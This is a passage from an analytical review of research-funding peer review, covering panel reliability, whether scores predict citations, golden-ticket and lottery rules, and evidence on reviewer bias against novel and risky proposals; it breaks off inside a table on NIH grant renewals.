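The evidence that panels diverged is also weaker than it appears from the alphas. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel average grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. One panel also became harsher overall, with an average final score of 38 against about 32 in each of the others. NIH's percentiles would remove much of that difference, but they wouldn't resolve the disagreement over an application like "Abel", which received a 20 from the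 harsh panel and a 50 from another.

Taken with the Finnish result, this is fair evidence that discussion doesn't make a panel's decisions more repeatable. The evidence that it makes them less repeatable comes from one small experiment.

Discussion may not change many decisions. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that it moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. That matters more when the funder can pay for few proposals. If it funds 20%, and discussion lifts 5% of all proposals over the line and drops another 5% below it, a quarter of the grants go to proposals that would not have been funded without discussion.

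Rankings changed far more in one national health funder's first review round. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* reports that only 13 of the 25 proposals with the best final scores had been in the top 25 after the initial phase. Discussion alone can't explain the change, because the later phase also added patients and other stakeholders, who tended to score more critically than the scientists. Agreement among all the reviewers appeared to rise here too.

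### Why agreement inside one panel is weak evidence

The earlier formula for a reviewer's score added up the deserved score $q$, shared bias $b$ and individual scatter $e$. A panel that talks needs another term:

$$s_{ipj} = q_j + b_j + g_{pj} + e_{ipj}$$

Here $g_{pj}$ is the opinion of proposal $j$ that panel $p$ forms in its meeting and a different panel might not have formed. Discussion tends to shrink $e$ because members move towards each other's views, but it can also enlarge $g$ because the view they move towards depends on how that particular conversation went.

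Let $Q$ be the variance between proposals that all panels would see, $G$ the variance of the panels' own opinions and $E$ the variance of individual scatter. For panels of $n$ members,

$$\text{agreement within a panel} = \frac{Q+G}{Q+G+E} \qquad \text{correlation between panels} = \frac{Q}{Q+G+E/n}$$

The panel's own opinion counts as agreement in the left-hand formula and as error in the right-hand one. In an invented example with panels of three, $Q$ is 1, $G$ is 0 and $E$ is 3 before discussion. Agreement within a panel is 0.25, and the averages of two panels correlate at 0.50. If discussion cuts $E$ to 0.5 and raises $G$ to 1.5, agreement within the panel rises to 0.83. A chairperson who saw only that number would conclude that the meeting had gone well, but the correlation between panels falls to 0.38.

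*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found a close match between individual and consensus scores, but the same three reviewers produced both, so the match is little evidence of what another three would have decided.

Repeating the review with a second panel reveals $g$, but not a bias $b$ that both panels share. A foundation with one standing committee can't observe even $g$, because it never gets a second opinion from outside that committee.

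### Two committees at NeurIPS

The largest experiments of this kind come from machine learning and concern papers rather than grants. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent 166 papers, about a tenth of the submissions, to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of them. Each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers and rejected more than half of those the other accepted.

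Two committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on about 35% of papers, so these committees did better than chance, but not by much. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the two committees disagreed on 23%. The other committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The conference had grown roughly fivefold between the two experiments, but its decisions don't seem to have become more arbitrary.

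Papers should be easier to judge than grant proposals, because a reviewer can inspect a paper's results but has to guess how proposed work will go. On the other hand, conference reviewers work quickly and in very large numbers, and a funder can choose its reviewers more carefully. The experiments show that committees of machine-learning researchers can differ widely over which good papers are best, but a funder can't assume that grant panels disagree at the same rate.

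### Scores and citations among funded grants

Most research on validity compares review scores with the papers and citations that a grant later produces. The most favourable result comes from Li and Agha (2015), whose paper is annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* They linked 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 to later publications, citations and patents.

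Li and Agha compared grants from the same study section and year. A percentile score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 19.6% fewer citations. Reviewers might simply have given good scores to people who already published well, so Li and Agha adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers and citations, which reduced the difference to 15.2%. Adjusting further for degrees, experience, past grants, institution and demographics reduced it to 14.8%. About a quarter of the original association therefore reflects information available in a CV and similar records, and the rest reflects something reviewers seem to have got from the application.

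The scores predicted results best among the top-scoring grants. Li and Agha estimated that a grant with a percentile near 0 would produce 0.05 more papers in the most cited 0.1% than one near the 10th percentile. Such papers are so rare that an extra 0.05 doubles the average number per grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. The scores didn't help screen out grants that would produce little-cited papers.

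Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and were much more pessimistic about how well scores predict results. They kept the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. They then measured how well the score separates grants with above-median citations from the rest, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that, in a random pair with one grant from each group, the more cited grant had the better score. It was 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

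Studies at NIH's heart, lung and blood institute had similar results. Danthi and colleagues (2014) found no correlation between percentile and productivity in 1,492 of the institute's grants, according to Fang and colleagues. Lauer and colleagues (2015) studied 6,873 of its grants over thirty years to see whether each led to a paper in the most cited tenth. Wang gives their AUC as 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

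These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 43 citations, which is a real average difference but very small compared with the usual spread between grants. When two grants' scores differ by ten percentile points, the one with the better score will receive more citations only slightly more than half the time. An AUC of 0.52 or 0.54 is about what we should expect from so weak a relationship.

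How useful the scores are therefore depends on who is using them. An institute that funds a thousand grants should welcome even a modest gain in their average results, but an applicant at the 12th percentile who lost to one at the 9th learns almost nothing from the scores about which project was better.

Fang and colleagues go too far in concluding that scores don't discriminate among grants with percentiles from 3 to 20. They base this partly on finding no significant differences between grants with neighbouring percentiles. But they estimate a slope of about ten citations per percentile point, and a difference that small would rarely be statistically significant between neighbours even if it were real. They also couldn't adjust citations for the year of the award, and mixing grants from 1980 with grants from 2008 can hide a relationship as well as create one. They suggest that reviewers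 identify the top 20% and that the agency choose among those by lottery or by its own priorities. That suggestion doesn't depend on whether they are right about this.

Others have proposed a lottery only for proposals close to the funding line. Heyard, Ott and colleagues note in *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias* that reviewers agree especially little on these proposals, and they developed a ranking method for the Swiss National Science Foundation that accounts for the uncertainty. According to Wang, they recommend drawing lots among proposals that the ranking can't separate. New Zealand's Health Research Council already allocates funding in one of its schemes by ballot after reviewers have filtered the applications.

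Outside NIH, Guthrie and colleagues (2018) reviewed 105 studies and, according to Wang, concluded that grant peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance. They considered bias against innovative work its clearest documented effect, and the evidence for that bias needs separate examination.

### Why funded grants can't settle the matter

All these studies compare only proposals that were funded, so they don't measure how well review panels do their main job, which is deciding which proposals to fund. The data leave out both the poor projects that NIH was right to reject and the good ones it rejected by mistake.

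Range restriction, which lowers agreement when only strong proposals remain, also lowers the correlation between scores and later success. Suppose that correlation is 0.30 across all applications, and that both measures follow bell curves. Among the best-scoring fifth, it would be about 0.15, even though reviewers are no worse at their job. In the data of Fang and colleagues, the percentile accounts for 0.78% of the variation in productivity, a correlation of about 0.09. If their grants were the top fifth of all applications, the correlation across all applications would be about 0.19. This estimate is rough because citations are far more lopsided than a bell curve, but it suggests that scores predict productivity better across all applications than among funded grants, though still weakly.

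About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had percentiles worse than 50, and within this small group, worse scores went with more citations. These grants can't stand in for the rejected applications missing from the data, because programme officers handpicked them. Officers who fund a project despite a terrible score presumably have a good reason, so the results for these grants reflect the officers' choices more than the quality of an ordinary application at the 60th percentile.

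A researcher also can't test whether a panel chose well by comparing the later work of rejected applicants with that of the winners. A grant pays for staff and equipment, which lead to papers even if the panel chose badly. For that reason, Li and Agha studied only funded grants, and they acknowledge that they couldn't directly assess whether NIH systematically rejects high-potential applications. They think this is unlikely because scores predicted outcomes well among the winners, but that inference assumes the pattern continues below the funding line.

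The 2009 economic stimulus, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, gave NIH extra money, and NIH's heart, lung and blood institute used some of it to fund 165 R01 grants that had missed the usual cutoff. Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared these with 458 grants that had met it. The extra grants were shorter and smaller, but Wang reports that their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the regular grants.

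So the institute's funding line didn't mark a visible drop in quality, and an institute with a bigger budget could probably have gone further down its list without wasting the money. But a comparison of 165 grants with 458 could have missed a real difference. Dividing by cost may also favor small grants, if the first few hundred thousand dollars of a project buy more than the last. And officials chose the 165 from the applications that had missed the cutoff, so the comparison doesn't show how an average rejected application would have done, let alone the worst ones.

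### Choosing among 10,625 rejected papers

Wang got around the missing data on rejections by studying conference papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning meeting, publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected submissions. Rejected papers describe research that has already been done, and they usually stay online and are often published elsewhere. Other people can then cite them, so it is possible to track at least part of what happens to rejected work.

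The study's immediate subject is the golden ticket, a rule that lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one of its programmes such a vote since 2017, and NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes trials. Supporters argue that averaging scores works against proposals that one reviewer loves and others dislike, and that the lone enthusiast may know something the others don't. NIH's Jon Lorsch made a similar point with his example of two applications that tied at 30, only one of which had an enthusiastic supporter.

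Such cases aren't rare. In the only set of votes on unfunded applications that Wang could obtain, from a Swiss grant call, 53 of 239 applications had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding boundary, but nobody knows what became of those 53.

Wang started with 21,857 submissions from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020 because of its unusual scoring scale, and kept the 10,625 that the conference had rejected and that had at least two scores. Each rule in the table ranks these rejected papers and picks enough from the top that the conference would have accepted 10% more papers each year. The outcome is a paper's citation percentile among all submissions from the same year, measured after two years of citations. A gain of 5 means that the chosen papers ranked 5 percentile points higher on average than papers drawn at random from the same rejected pool.

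| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.91 | –0.26 to 4.29 |
| Strongest lone support | –1.12 | –3.58 to 1.02 |

"Lone support" is the gap between a paper's best score and its next best, adjusted for its average score and number of reviewers. Choosing papers by average score beat choosing them by lone support by 7.75 percentile points (interval 4.35 to 11.09). Lone support did about as well as a lottery. Wang could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction at this budget, but not when the extra places came to 5% of the accepted papers. Wang set the 5-point margin after seeing preliminary results, which somewhat weakens the claim of equivalence.

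Choosing papers by their highest single score did nearly as well as choosing by their average. A defender of golden tickets could therefore object to adjusting for the average, since a real reviewer would use the ticket on a favourite paper without doing so. But papers with one very high score also tend to have high averages. When Wang removed the part of the highest score that the average could predict, what remained did no better than a lottery.

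Another of Wang's comparisons comes closest to Lorsch's two applications. It paired rejected papers from the same year that had the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it at or above the acceptance bar. In the 698 pairs where both papers had citation records, the paper with that reviewer's support ranked 0.17 points higher, with an interval from –2.60 to 2.76. The reviewer's support therefore added no detectable predictive information beyond the average score.

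This is also evidence about validity, because average scores predicted citations among rejected papers, which grant studies can't examine. The conference's endorsement can't explain the difference in citations, since none of these papers received it. The effect was again modest, a gain of 6.63 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Wang could trace two-year citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. Coverage was at least 96% in each year up to 2021 but between 55% and 61% afterwards. The ranking of the two main rules stayed the same under three assumptions about the missing papers. Without any assumption, the range of possible results is too wide to conclude anything about the full pool. If the papers that lone supporters were right about are the untraced ones, the analysis would not detect it.

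The study also tests scores, not actual golden tickets, which none of its reviewers had. A reviewer with only one ticket might save it for a case where they know something they can't express in a score. At the smallest budget, equal to 1% of accepted papers, lone support was 3.77 points ahead of the lottery, with an interval from –6.62 to 10.35. It could therefore be quite valuable or actively harmful in the most extreme cases, where reviewers would probably use their tickets.

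When a funder has money for a few more projects, the finding still puts the burden of proof on anyone who would rather fund a lone champion's picks than the next projects on the existing list. Going further down the list requires no extra administration and worked better here.

### What citations leave out

Nearly all the evidence on validity uses citations, because they are easier to count than most other outcomes. Li and Agha wanted to link grants to health and survival, which NIH exists to improve, but found such measures too difficult to construct for their study. A trial that persuades doctors to abandon a useless treatment may do more good than a laboratory method with ten times as many citations.

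Average citation percentiles are also a poor measure of rare successes. The most cited paper of its year ranks barely above the paper at the 99th percentile, even if only the first founded a new field. Wang warns that a rule with no advantage on average could still be better at finding such papers. This matters particularly for golden tickets, whose defenders expect many failures and hope for a few exceptional results. Two years is also a short time for readers to discover an unfamiliar idea.

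Established scientists are cited partly because they are well known, and a result in a crowded field can draw citations from more people than an equally good one in a small field. Comparing grants within a study section or papers within a conference only partly corrects for this. In alignment, a useful theorem in agent foundations could collect far fewer citations than a routine experiment on language models because many more people write papers about language models.

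Reviewers and the researchers who cite the work often belong to the same community. If they share an unjustified dislike of some approach, they will give it poor scores as reviewers and won't cite it as authors. The scores will then predict citations very well, and anyone who uses citations to test the scores' validity will conclude that the reviewers were right.

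## Novelty: whether reviewers mark down new ideas

The complaint that reviewers dislike new ideas is hard to test because somebody has to decide which ideas are new. If researchers ask experts to decide, the experts may share the opinions being studied. Most researchers therefore use a computer to compare each proposal, or the applicant's earlier papers, with the published literature. Novelty in this sense means how far a proposal departs from earlier work, which is separate from how likely it is to fail. For example, a chemist who runs a routine test on a compound nobody has examined is doing something new but fairly safe.

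### Measuring novelty

Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, survey the measures of novelty in use. The most direct one for proposals uses Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a fixed list of terms that librarians use to index biomedical papers. A proposal with 12 headings has $12 \times 11/2 = 66$ pairs of headings, and its novelty is the share of those pairs that appear in no earlier paper.

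Another measure counts a paper as novel if it cites two journals that no earlier paper cited together, and as more novel if the journals cover distant subjects, such as kidneys and bridges. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan developed their version in *Bias against novelty in science*, using 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. Researchers who can't get the text of proposals apply this measure to the applicant's earlier papers, so their results describe the applicant's record rather than the idea under review.

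Researchers can also measure novelty by dating the first appearance of a paper's main idea in the literature, or by comparing the paper's text with earlier texts. To compare texts, software turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts, and a text far from all earlier ones counts as novel. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, text-based measures are better than citation-based ones at identifying Nobel Prize-winning papers.

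These measures can disagree about the same proposal. Suppose a nephrologist who has spent her career on dialysis proposes to use bacteriophages (viruses that kill bacteria) to prevent the kidney stones that some infections cause. Suppose also that no published paper pairs the heading for bacteriophages with any of three other headings in her proposal.

| Measure | What the computer finds | Result |
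|---|---|---|
| New pairs of subject headings | 3 of 66 pairs are new, and most proposals have none | Highly novel |
| First-time journal combinations in her past papers | She has always cited the same kidney journals | Not novel |
| Age of the main idea | Biologists discovered bacteriophages over a century ago | Old |
| Distance between texts | The abstract resembles those of other bacteriophage trials, with a different organ | Somewhat novel |

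A funder that rejects her would look biased against novelty by the first measure but not by the second. The difference matters below because the main experiment measured the novelty of proposals, while most studies of real funders measured the novelty of people.

### An experiment at Harvard Medical School

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues modified a real grant competition for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease for their study *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). The competition drew 150 single-author proposals of about six pages each. The best twelve won $2,500 each and became the basis for a second round with $1 million in seed grants.

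The reviewers were 142 accomplished members of the medical school's faculty. Some had published on the disease, some hadn't but had a co-author who had, and some had no connection with it. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for their likely impact on patients, care or research, on a scale from 1 to 10 (best). That produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, or about 14 reviewers per proposal. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's names, and the reviewers worked alone.

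The reviewers disagreed with one another about as much as reviewers elsewhere do. Differences between proposals accounted for 26% of the variation in scores. Correcting for the share expected by chance gives an ICC of roughly 0.2, close to the lowest ICC among the Norwegian funders.

The experiment's first finding is that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Boudreau and colleagues measured this intellectual distance by comparing the subject headings of a reviewer's papers with those of the proposal. From the closest pairing to the most distant, scores rose by 1.10 points, or by 0.86 after adjusting for each reviewer's general harshness. Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave 0.37 points more than those who had. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that distance itself affects scores, perhaps because specialists notice more flaws.

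Boudreau and colleagues also calculated that using only the closest reviewer's score would have moved the average proposal by 31.8 places out of 150. Some large shift is expected, because any single reviewer's ranking would differ a good deal from one based on the average of 14 reviewers' scores.

Boudreau and colleagues also found a novelty penalty. They measured novelty by new pairs of subject headings and estimated that, other things being equal, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. Nearly all of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals.

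*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), the earlier working paper, described the penalty as uniform. It reported that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. In the published version, however, reviewers reward moderately new ideas and mark down only very new ones.

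The evidence for this penalty is much weaker than the evidence on distance. An experimenter can randomly assign reviewers to proposals, but can't randomly make a proposal novel. Novel proposals may differ from the others in topic, writing or author, so Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for all of these. They had the necessary details only for applicants from the host university, which reduced the sample to 689 reviewer-proposal pairs, or about 49 proposals at 14 reviewers each.

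Without adjustments, the gap was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so the data are compatible with no gap. Nearly all of the penalty appears only after the adjustments.

That could be legitimate. If novel proposals tended to come from stronger applicants, a simple comparison would hide a penalty that adjusting for the applicants would reveal. Boudreau and colleagues defend their estimate by showing that further controls don't shrink it, and that their controls explain nearly as much of the variation as a separate term for each proposal would. The second argument offers limited reassurance, because with about 49 proposals and a term for each topic, a model can reproduce most of the differences in average scores without having found their causes. In the same model, having an introductory section adds 1.85 points to a proposal's score, which is hard to believe. Novelty is also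 the same for every reviewer of a proposal, so the 689 scores contain only about 49 separate observations of it.

The experiment therefore suggests that reviewers mark down very novel proposals, but it gives little indication of how much. If the penalty is real, it is a bias rather than noise, and Boudreau and colleagues found that the scores of novel proposals varied no more than those of other proposals.

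Boudreau and colleagues also found no sign that reviewers were especially hard on novel proposals close to their own work, as they might be if they were protecting their own interests. The researchers think it more likely that experts misread ideas outside what they know.

### Applicants with unusual records at the European Research Council

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund basic research and asked it to encourage "high risk/high gain" work. Up to 2013 it received about 43,000 applications and funded about 4,400. Its grants averaged €2 million over five years.

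Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) studied those years in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, measuring novelty by first-time journal combinations in applicants' earlier papers. Applicants with highly novel papers were less likely to win a grant. This was also true among applicants with excellent publications, so the panels weren't just rejecting people whose unusual work had attracted no attention. The penalty was greater for early-career applicants and those outside top host institutions.

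The working paper *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) used the same measure and called it a proxy for risk. The later wording is better, because an unusual reference list shows that someone has combined distant subjects but doesn't show that their next project is likely to fail.

Early-career applicants who won grants later produced more highly novel work than those rejected at the second stage, partly because the rejected applicants produced less of it than before. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rejected applicants had learned that novelty isn't rewarded. If so, the penalty harms science beyond the rejected grants, because it also changes what people propose next. But losing a grant can have other effects, such as leaving a young researcher without the money for an ambitious project.

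Science|Business reported that the ERC had failed to support people with novel records. The council's president, Maria Leptin, replied in the same publication, welcoming the study but objecting to that conclusion. She wrote that the measure captures only one aspect of novelty and that the researchers hadn't seen the proposals or the panels' comments. She also described the difference in success rates as slight.

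Her point about measurement is fair, since a person with unusual papers may submit a conventional proposal, and the nephrologist did the reverse. But random mislabelling would normally hide a penalty rather than create one. For the result not to reflect a penalty on novelty, unusual records would have to be correlated with something else that panels reasonably dislike and that the study didn't adjust for.

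Leptin points to interdisciplinarity as one possible explanation. Proposals that span two fields have a slightly lower chance at the ERC, to the dismay of its panels. Many applicants who count as novel probably write such proposals, because the novelty measure is based on citations to journals that are rarely cited together, and those often belong to different fields. Veugelers and colleagues themselves cite an analysis of more than 18,000 Australian proposals in which success fell as interdisciplinarity rose. The applicant is at a disadvantage whether the cause is novelty or interdisciplinarity, but the remedies differ. If each panel understands only half of a proposal, sending it to two panels may help more than telling reviewers to be bolder.

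Leptin overstates the effect of seniority when she writes that the difference didn't appear among senior applicants or those from top research environments. Franzoni and Veugelers report that early-career applicants at top institutions escaped the penalty, but they describe the penalty for senior applicants only as smaller and less significant than for early-career ones. The panels seem to have tolerated unusual work more from people they already had reason to trust. If they had simply disliked such work, they would have marked it down whoever had done it.

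The results may also be out of date. Leptin says the ERC has since removed feasibility from its first-step evaluation criteria because the criterion worked against high-risk projects.

### A Swiss programme for breakthrough research

SINERGIA, a programme of the Swiss National Science Foundation, funds breakthrough research by teams of established scientists. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) studied 255 applications from 2008 to 2012, of which 114 (45%) won funding. It counted a scientist as novel if, in the previous three years, he or she had published a paper citing a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together and that at least twenty later papers reused within five years.

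The reuse rule is sensible, since some combinations are new only because they are pointless. But it means the measure uses hindsight, because some of the later papers had not appeared when the committee met.

Applications led by a novel scientist scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale. Ayoubi and colleagues also report that these applications were 31% less likely to be funded, but their estimate is a drop of 31 percentage points, which is much larger than a 31% reduction when the average success rate is 45%.

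That figure is based on very few decisions. Only about 35 applications had a novel leader, and about 10 of them won, compared with 47% of the rest. At that rate, 16 or 17 of them would have won, so the difference before adjustment is six or seven grants. Adjusting for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, institutions and other characteristics raises the estimated penalty to 31 points, just as adjustments increased the penalty in the Harvard experiment.

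Teams in which up to a third of the members were novel did about as well as teams with none, and the penalty appeared only above that share. The average share of novel scientists was also nearly as high in applications with the top grade (22%) as in those with the bottom grade (24%), and lower in those with grades from 3 to 5 (11–13%). Only 22 applications received the top grade, so their high share may be due to chance, but the committee doesn't seem to have rejected novelty automatically.

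Novel scientists made up 17% of SINERGIA's applicants but only 5% of the eligible Swiss scientists who didn't apply, so a shortage of novel applicants can't explain a shortage of novel winners here.

A study of France's national research agency is often cited alongside these two. Franzoni and Veugelers write in their text that researchers with novel records were not more likely to win funding, which would not be a penalty, but in their summary table they report that these researchers were less likely to win it, which would be.

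### The age of ideas in NIH-funded papers

Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) compared biomedical papers with and without NIH support, dating each paper's main idea by its first appearance in the literature. According to Stephan and Franzoni (2023), papers built on middle-aged ideas have been more likely to have NIH support since the 2000s than papers built on newer or older ones. The 1990s data did not show this pattern. Franzoni and Veugelers put the peak in support at ideas 7 to 10 years old.

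This is weaker evidence about reviewers than it may appear, because Packalen and Bhattacharya compared published papers, not accepted and rejected proposals. The pattern could come from what people chose to propose. Ideas also age between review and publication. If a scientist applies to work on a two-year-old idea, waits a year for the money and publishes three years later, the idea was young when the reviewers saw it but is six years old in the data.

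Delay alone wouldn't explain why the hump appeared only after the 1990s, unless the delays grew. The change over time suggests that NIH's portfolio has moved away from the newest ideas, but it doesn't show whether reviewers, applicants or the agency's priorities caused the shift.

### A penalty that appears in the meeting

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, has reviewers score proposals independently before a panel meets to recommend winners, so Feliciani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) could look for a novelty penalty at each stage. Their working paper covers ten years of applications. Unlike the European and Swiss studies, it measures the novelty of the proposals themselves, using new subject headings, new pairs of headings and new phrases. Franzoni and Veugelers summarise the results, and Franzoni also co-wrote the working paper.

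Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar average scores. After the panel meetings, though, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score and budget in the same call. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals overall, so this is a relative reduction of 7–9%.

This effect is far smaller than the Swiss estimate, but it is more convincing evidence about decisions because it comes from comparing proposals that reviewers had rated equally. It doesn't prove that the panels were wrong, because members might have found real problems during discussion that the written scores didn't reflect.

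Franzoni and Veugelers suggest that panels looking for agreement favour proposals that nobody strongly objects to. Very new ideas are easier to attack because less earlier work supports them. Discussion made the NIH mock panels differ more from each other, but the Danish results suggest that it can also bias many panels in the same direction. A funder could avoid the part of the penalty that comes from discussion by averaging reviewers' independent scores, and the Finnish experiment found that this would not make decisions less repeatable.

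Feliciani's team prefers other remedies. In their simulations, golden tickets helped to avoid the penalty, and so did partial lotteries in some cases. Wang's analysis of rejected conference papers found no clear advantage for papers with a lone supporter, but it measured later citations, whereas the simulations measured whether a rule selects more novel proposals. A golden ticket could select more novel work without selecting work that is cited more, so a funder should decide which it wants before adopting one.

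### Evidence that evaluators favour novelty

The largest study with the opposite result, *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022), examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 journals from a physics publisher. It scored manuscripts as more novel when they cited more unusual combinations of journals. Manuscripts in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth.

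Editors were part of the reason, because they favoured novel manuscripts even when the reviewers' recommendations were the same. The Danish panels did the reverse with equally scored proposals. Conventional manuscripts also did better, with a gap of 16.3 points between the most and least conventional fifths. A manuscript can be both highly novel and highly conventional, because novelty is measured from the most unusual combinations in its reference list and conventionality from the typical ones. Papers that added something unusual to a familiar base had the best chances.

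This evidence isn't about grants, but it is still relevant because the reviewers come from the same scientific communities. The sample is also much larger than in the Harvard or Swiss studies. If scientists generally disliked unfamiliar combinations, that dislike should have shown up here.

But a journal reviewer can see whether the new idea worked. Authors rarely submit manuscripts about ideas that failed completely, whereas a grant reviewer always has to consider that possibility. Editors also want papers that attract attention, and a disappointing paper does them little harm. The contrast therefore suggests that grant reviewers worry more about what might go wrong with a new idea than about its newness.

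NIH's renewal decisions offer some support for this. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) found that grants with signs of greater risk-taking were less likely to be renewed, but novelty was positively associated with renewal. Renewal panels, like journals, can look at results before they decide.

These findings make a universal bias against novelty unlikely. Reviewers may still penalize novelty in first-time grant decisions, especially when the proposal is very novel or the applicant has no established reputation.

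### Whether the lower scores could be correct

A reviewer who gives a novel proposal a low score may be predicting its results accurately. Many new ideas are new because earlier researchers saw good reasons not to try them. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, since nobody knows what the 150 proposals in their study would have achieved.

Studies of completed research give mixed results on whether novel work has more impact. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a "pivot penalty", in which researchers' new work has less impact the further it moves from their previous work. They also cite a study of chemical research in which jumps beyond current knowledge were more likely to have a high impact but also more likely to fail, and the average reward was small. Wang and colleagues, however, found that papers citing new combinations of journals received more citations on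 average, with more variation. That average leaves out projects that produced nothing to publish, so it overstates what a funder should expect from novel proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues argue against the accurate-forecast explanation on the grounds that, if scores reflected the true prospects of novel projects, they should vary more, because the outcomes of novel projects do. This doesn't follow, because reviewers can agree about how uncertain a project's outcome is. Ten reviewers can all think a project has a one-in-ten chance of a great success and give it the same middling score.

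A better test compares the outcomes of funded projects that received the same score. Suppose a funder supports every proposal that scores 7 or more out of 10, and reviewers wrongly take a point off novel ones. Novel projects that score 7 then deserve an 8, so they should do better than conventional projects with the same score. If the lower scores for novel proposals are accurate, the two groups should do equally well.

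A similar pattern appeared at the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, where interdisciplinary teams were less likely to win funding. Franzoni and Veugelers report that those that did win tended to be more successful. This is consistent with reviewers holding such teams to a higher standard. It could also happen without bias if the teams' proposals varied more in quality, because the few that won might then be well above the funding line. Comparing only projects close to the line would help distinguish these explanations.

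The test also needs enough time. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers take longer to become highly cited and tend to appear in journals with lower impact factors (a measure of a journal's average citations). A funder that checks its decisions against two or three years of citations could conclude that its reviewers were right to reject novel work only because the citations had not yet accumulated. To learn whether the reviewers were right, it would have to fund a random selection of the highly novel proposals its panels had rejected and follow them for perhaps a decade.

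## Risk: how funding can be cautious without dislike of new ideas

Reviewers who welcome new ideas may still turn down a project because they expect it to fail. A project is risky if its possible results vary widely, or if nobody can say much about what they might be, whether or not the idea is new. A funder could therefore end up with a cautious set of grants even if none of its reviewers disliked novelty, and telling them to be more open-minded wouldn't help much.

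### New but not very risky, and risky but not new

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives the link between the bacterium *H. pylori* and stomach ulcers as an example of novelty without much scientific risk. Doctors had blamed ulcers on stress and acid for decades when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in the 1980s that the bacterium caused them. The idea was startling but simple to test. They looked for the bacteria in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that they caused gastritis. The main risk was that other doctors wouldn't believe them.

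Judah Folkman's research on how tumours acquire a blood supply is closer to an example of risk without novelty. Few scientists joined him for over a decade because his findings seemed uncertain and were technically hard to build on. By the time others took up the subject, it may no longer have counted as new, but a newcomer's project could still have failed.

Projects can also fail in different ways. In the late 1970s, Genentech and the University of California, San Francisco raced to make insulin with recombinant DNA. Researchers already knew how to splice genes, so few doubted that the method could work in principle. But a team could fail to get a properly folded protein, or succeed just after its rival.

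Franzoni and Stephan also distinguish risk from ambiguity. If similar trials have succeeded one time in five, a reviewer can treat the next one as a gamble with known odds. But if nobody has tried anything similar, the reviewer has no basis for estimating the odds and may mark the proposal down for that reason alone.

Risk is not valuable in itself. The Human Genome Project was very likely to succeed when it began, and it was widely expected to be important. Franzoni and Veugelers point out that many risky proposals have no real chance of a breakthrough. A funder should accept risk when the possible gain is large enough to justify it. The evidence on whether funders do this comes mainly from one large study of NIH grants.

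### Which NIH grants win renewal

An R01 grant runs for a few years, and then the scientist can compete for another cycle of funding. Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 of these cycles, awarded by NIH to 37,222 investigators between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed 45.2% of them.

They built four measures of risk from the papers that each grant produced. They compared renewal rates after adjusting for the investigator's age, degree, gender, past citations and past NIH funding; the institution's NIH funding; and the year, the length of the grant and the study section. The table shows how much the renewal rates of the safest and riskiest tenths of grants differed from that of the grants in between, in percentage points.

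| Measure | A grant counts as risky if | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its most and least cited papers are far apart in citation rank | +5.1 | –4.4 | 9.5 |
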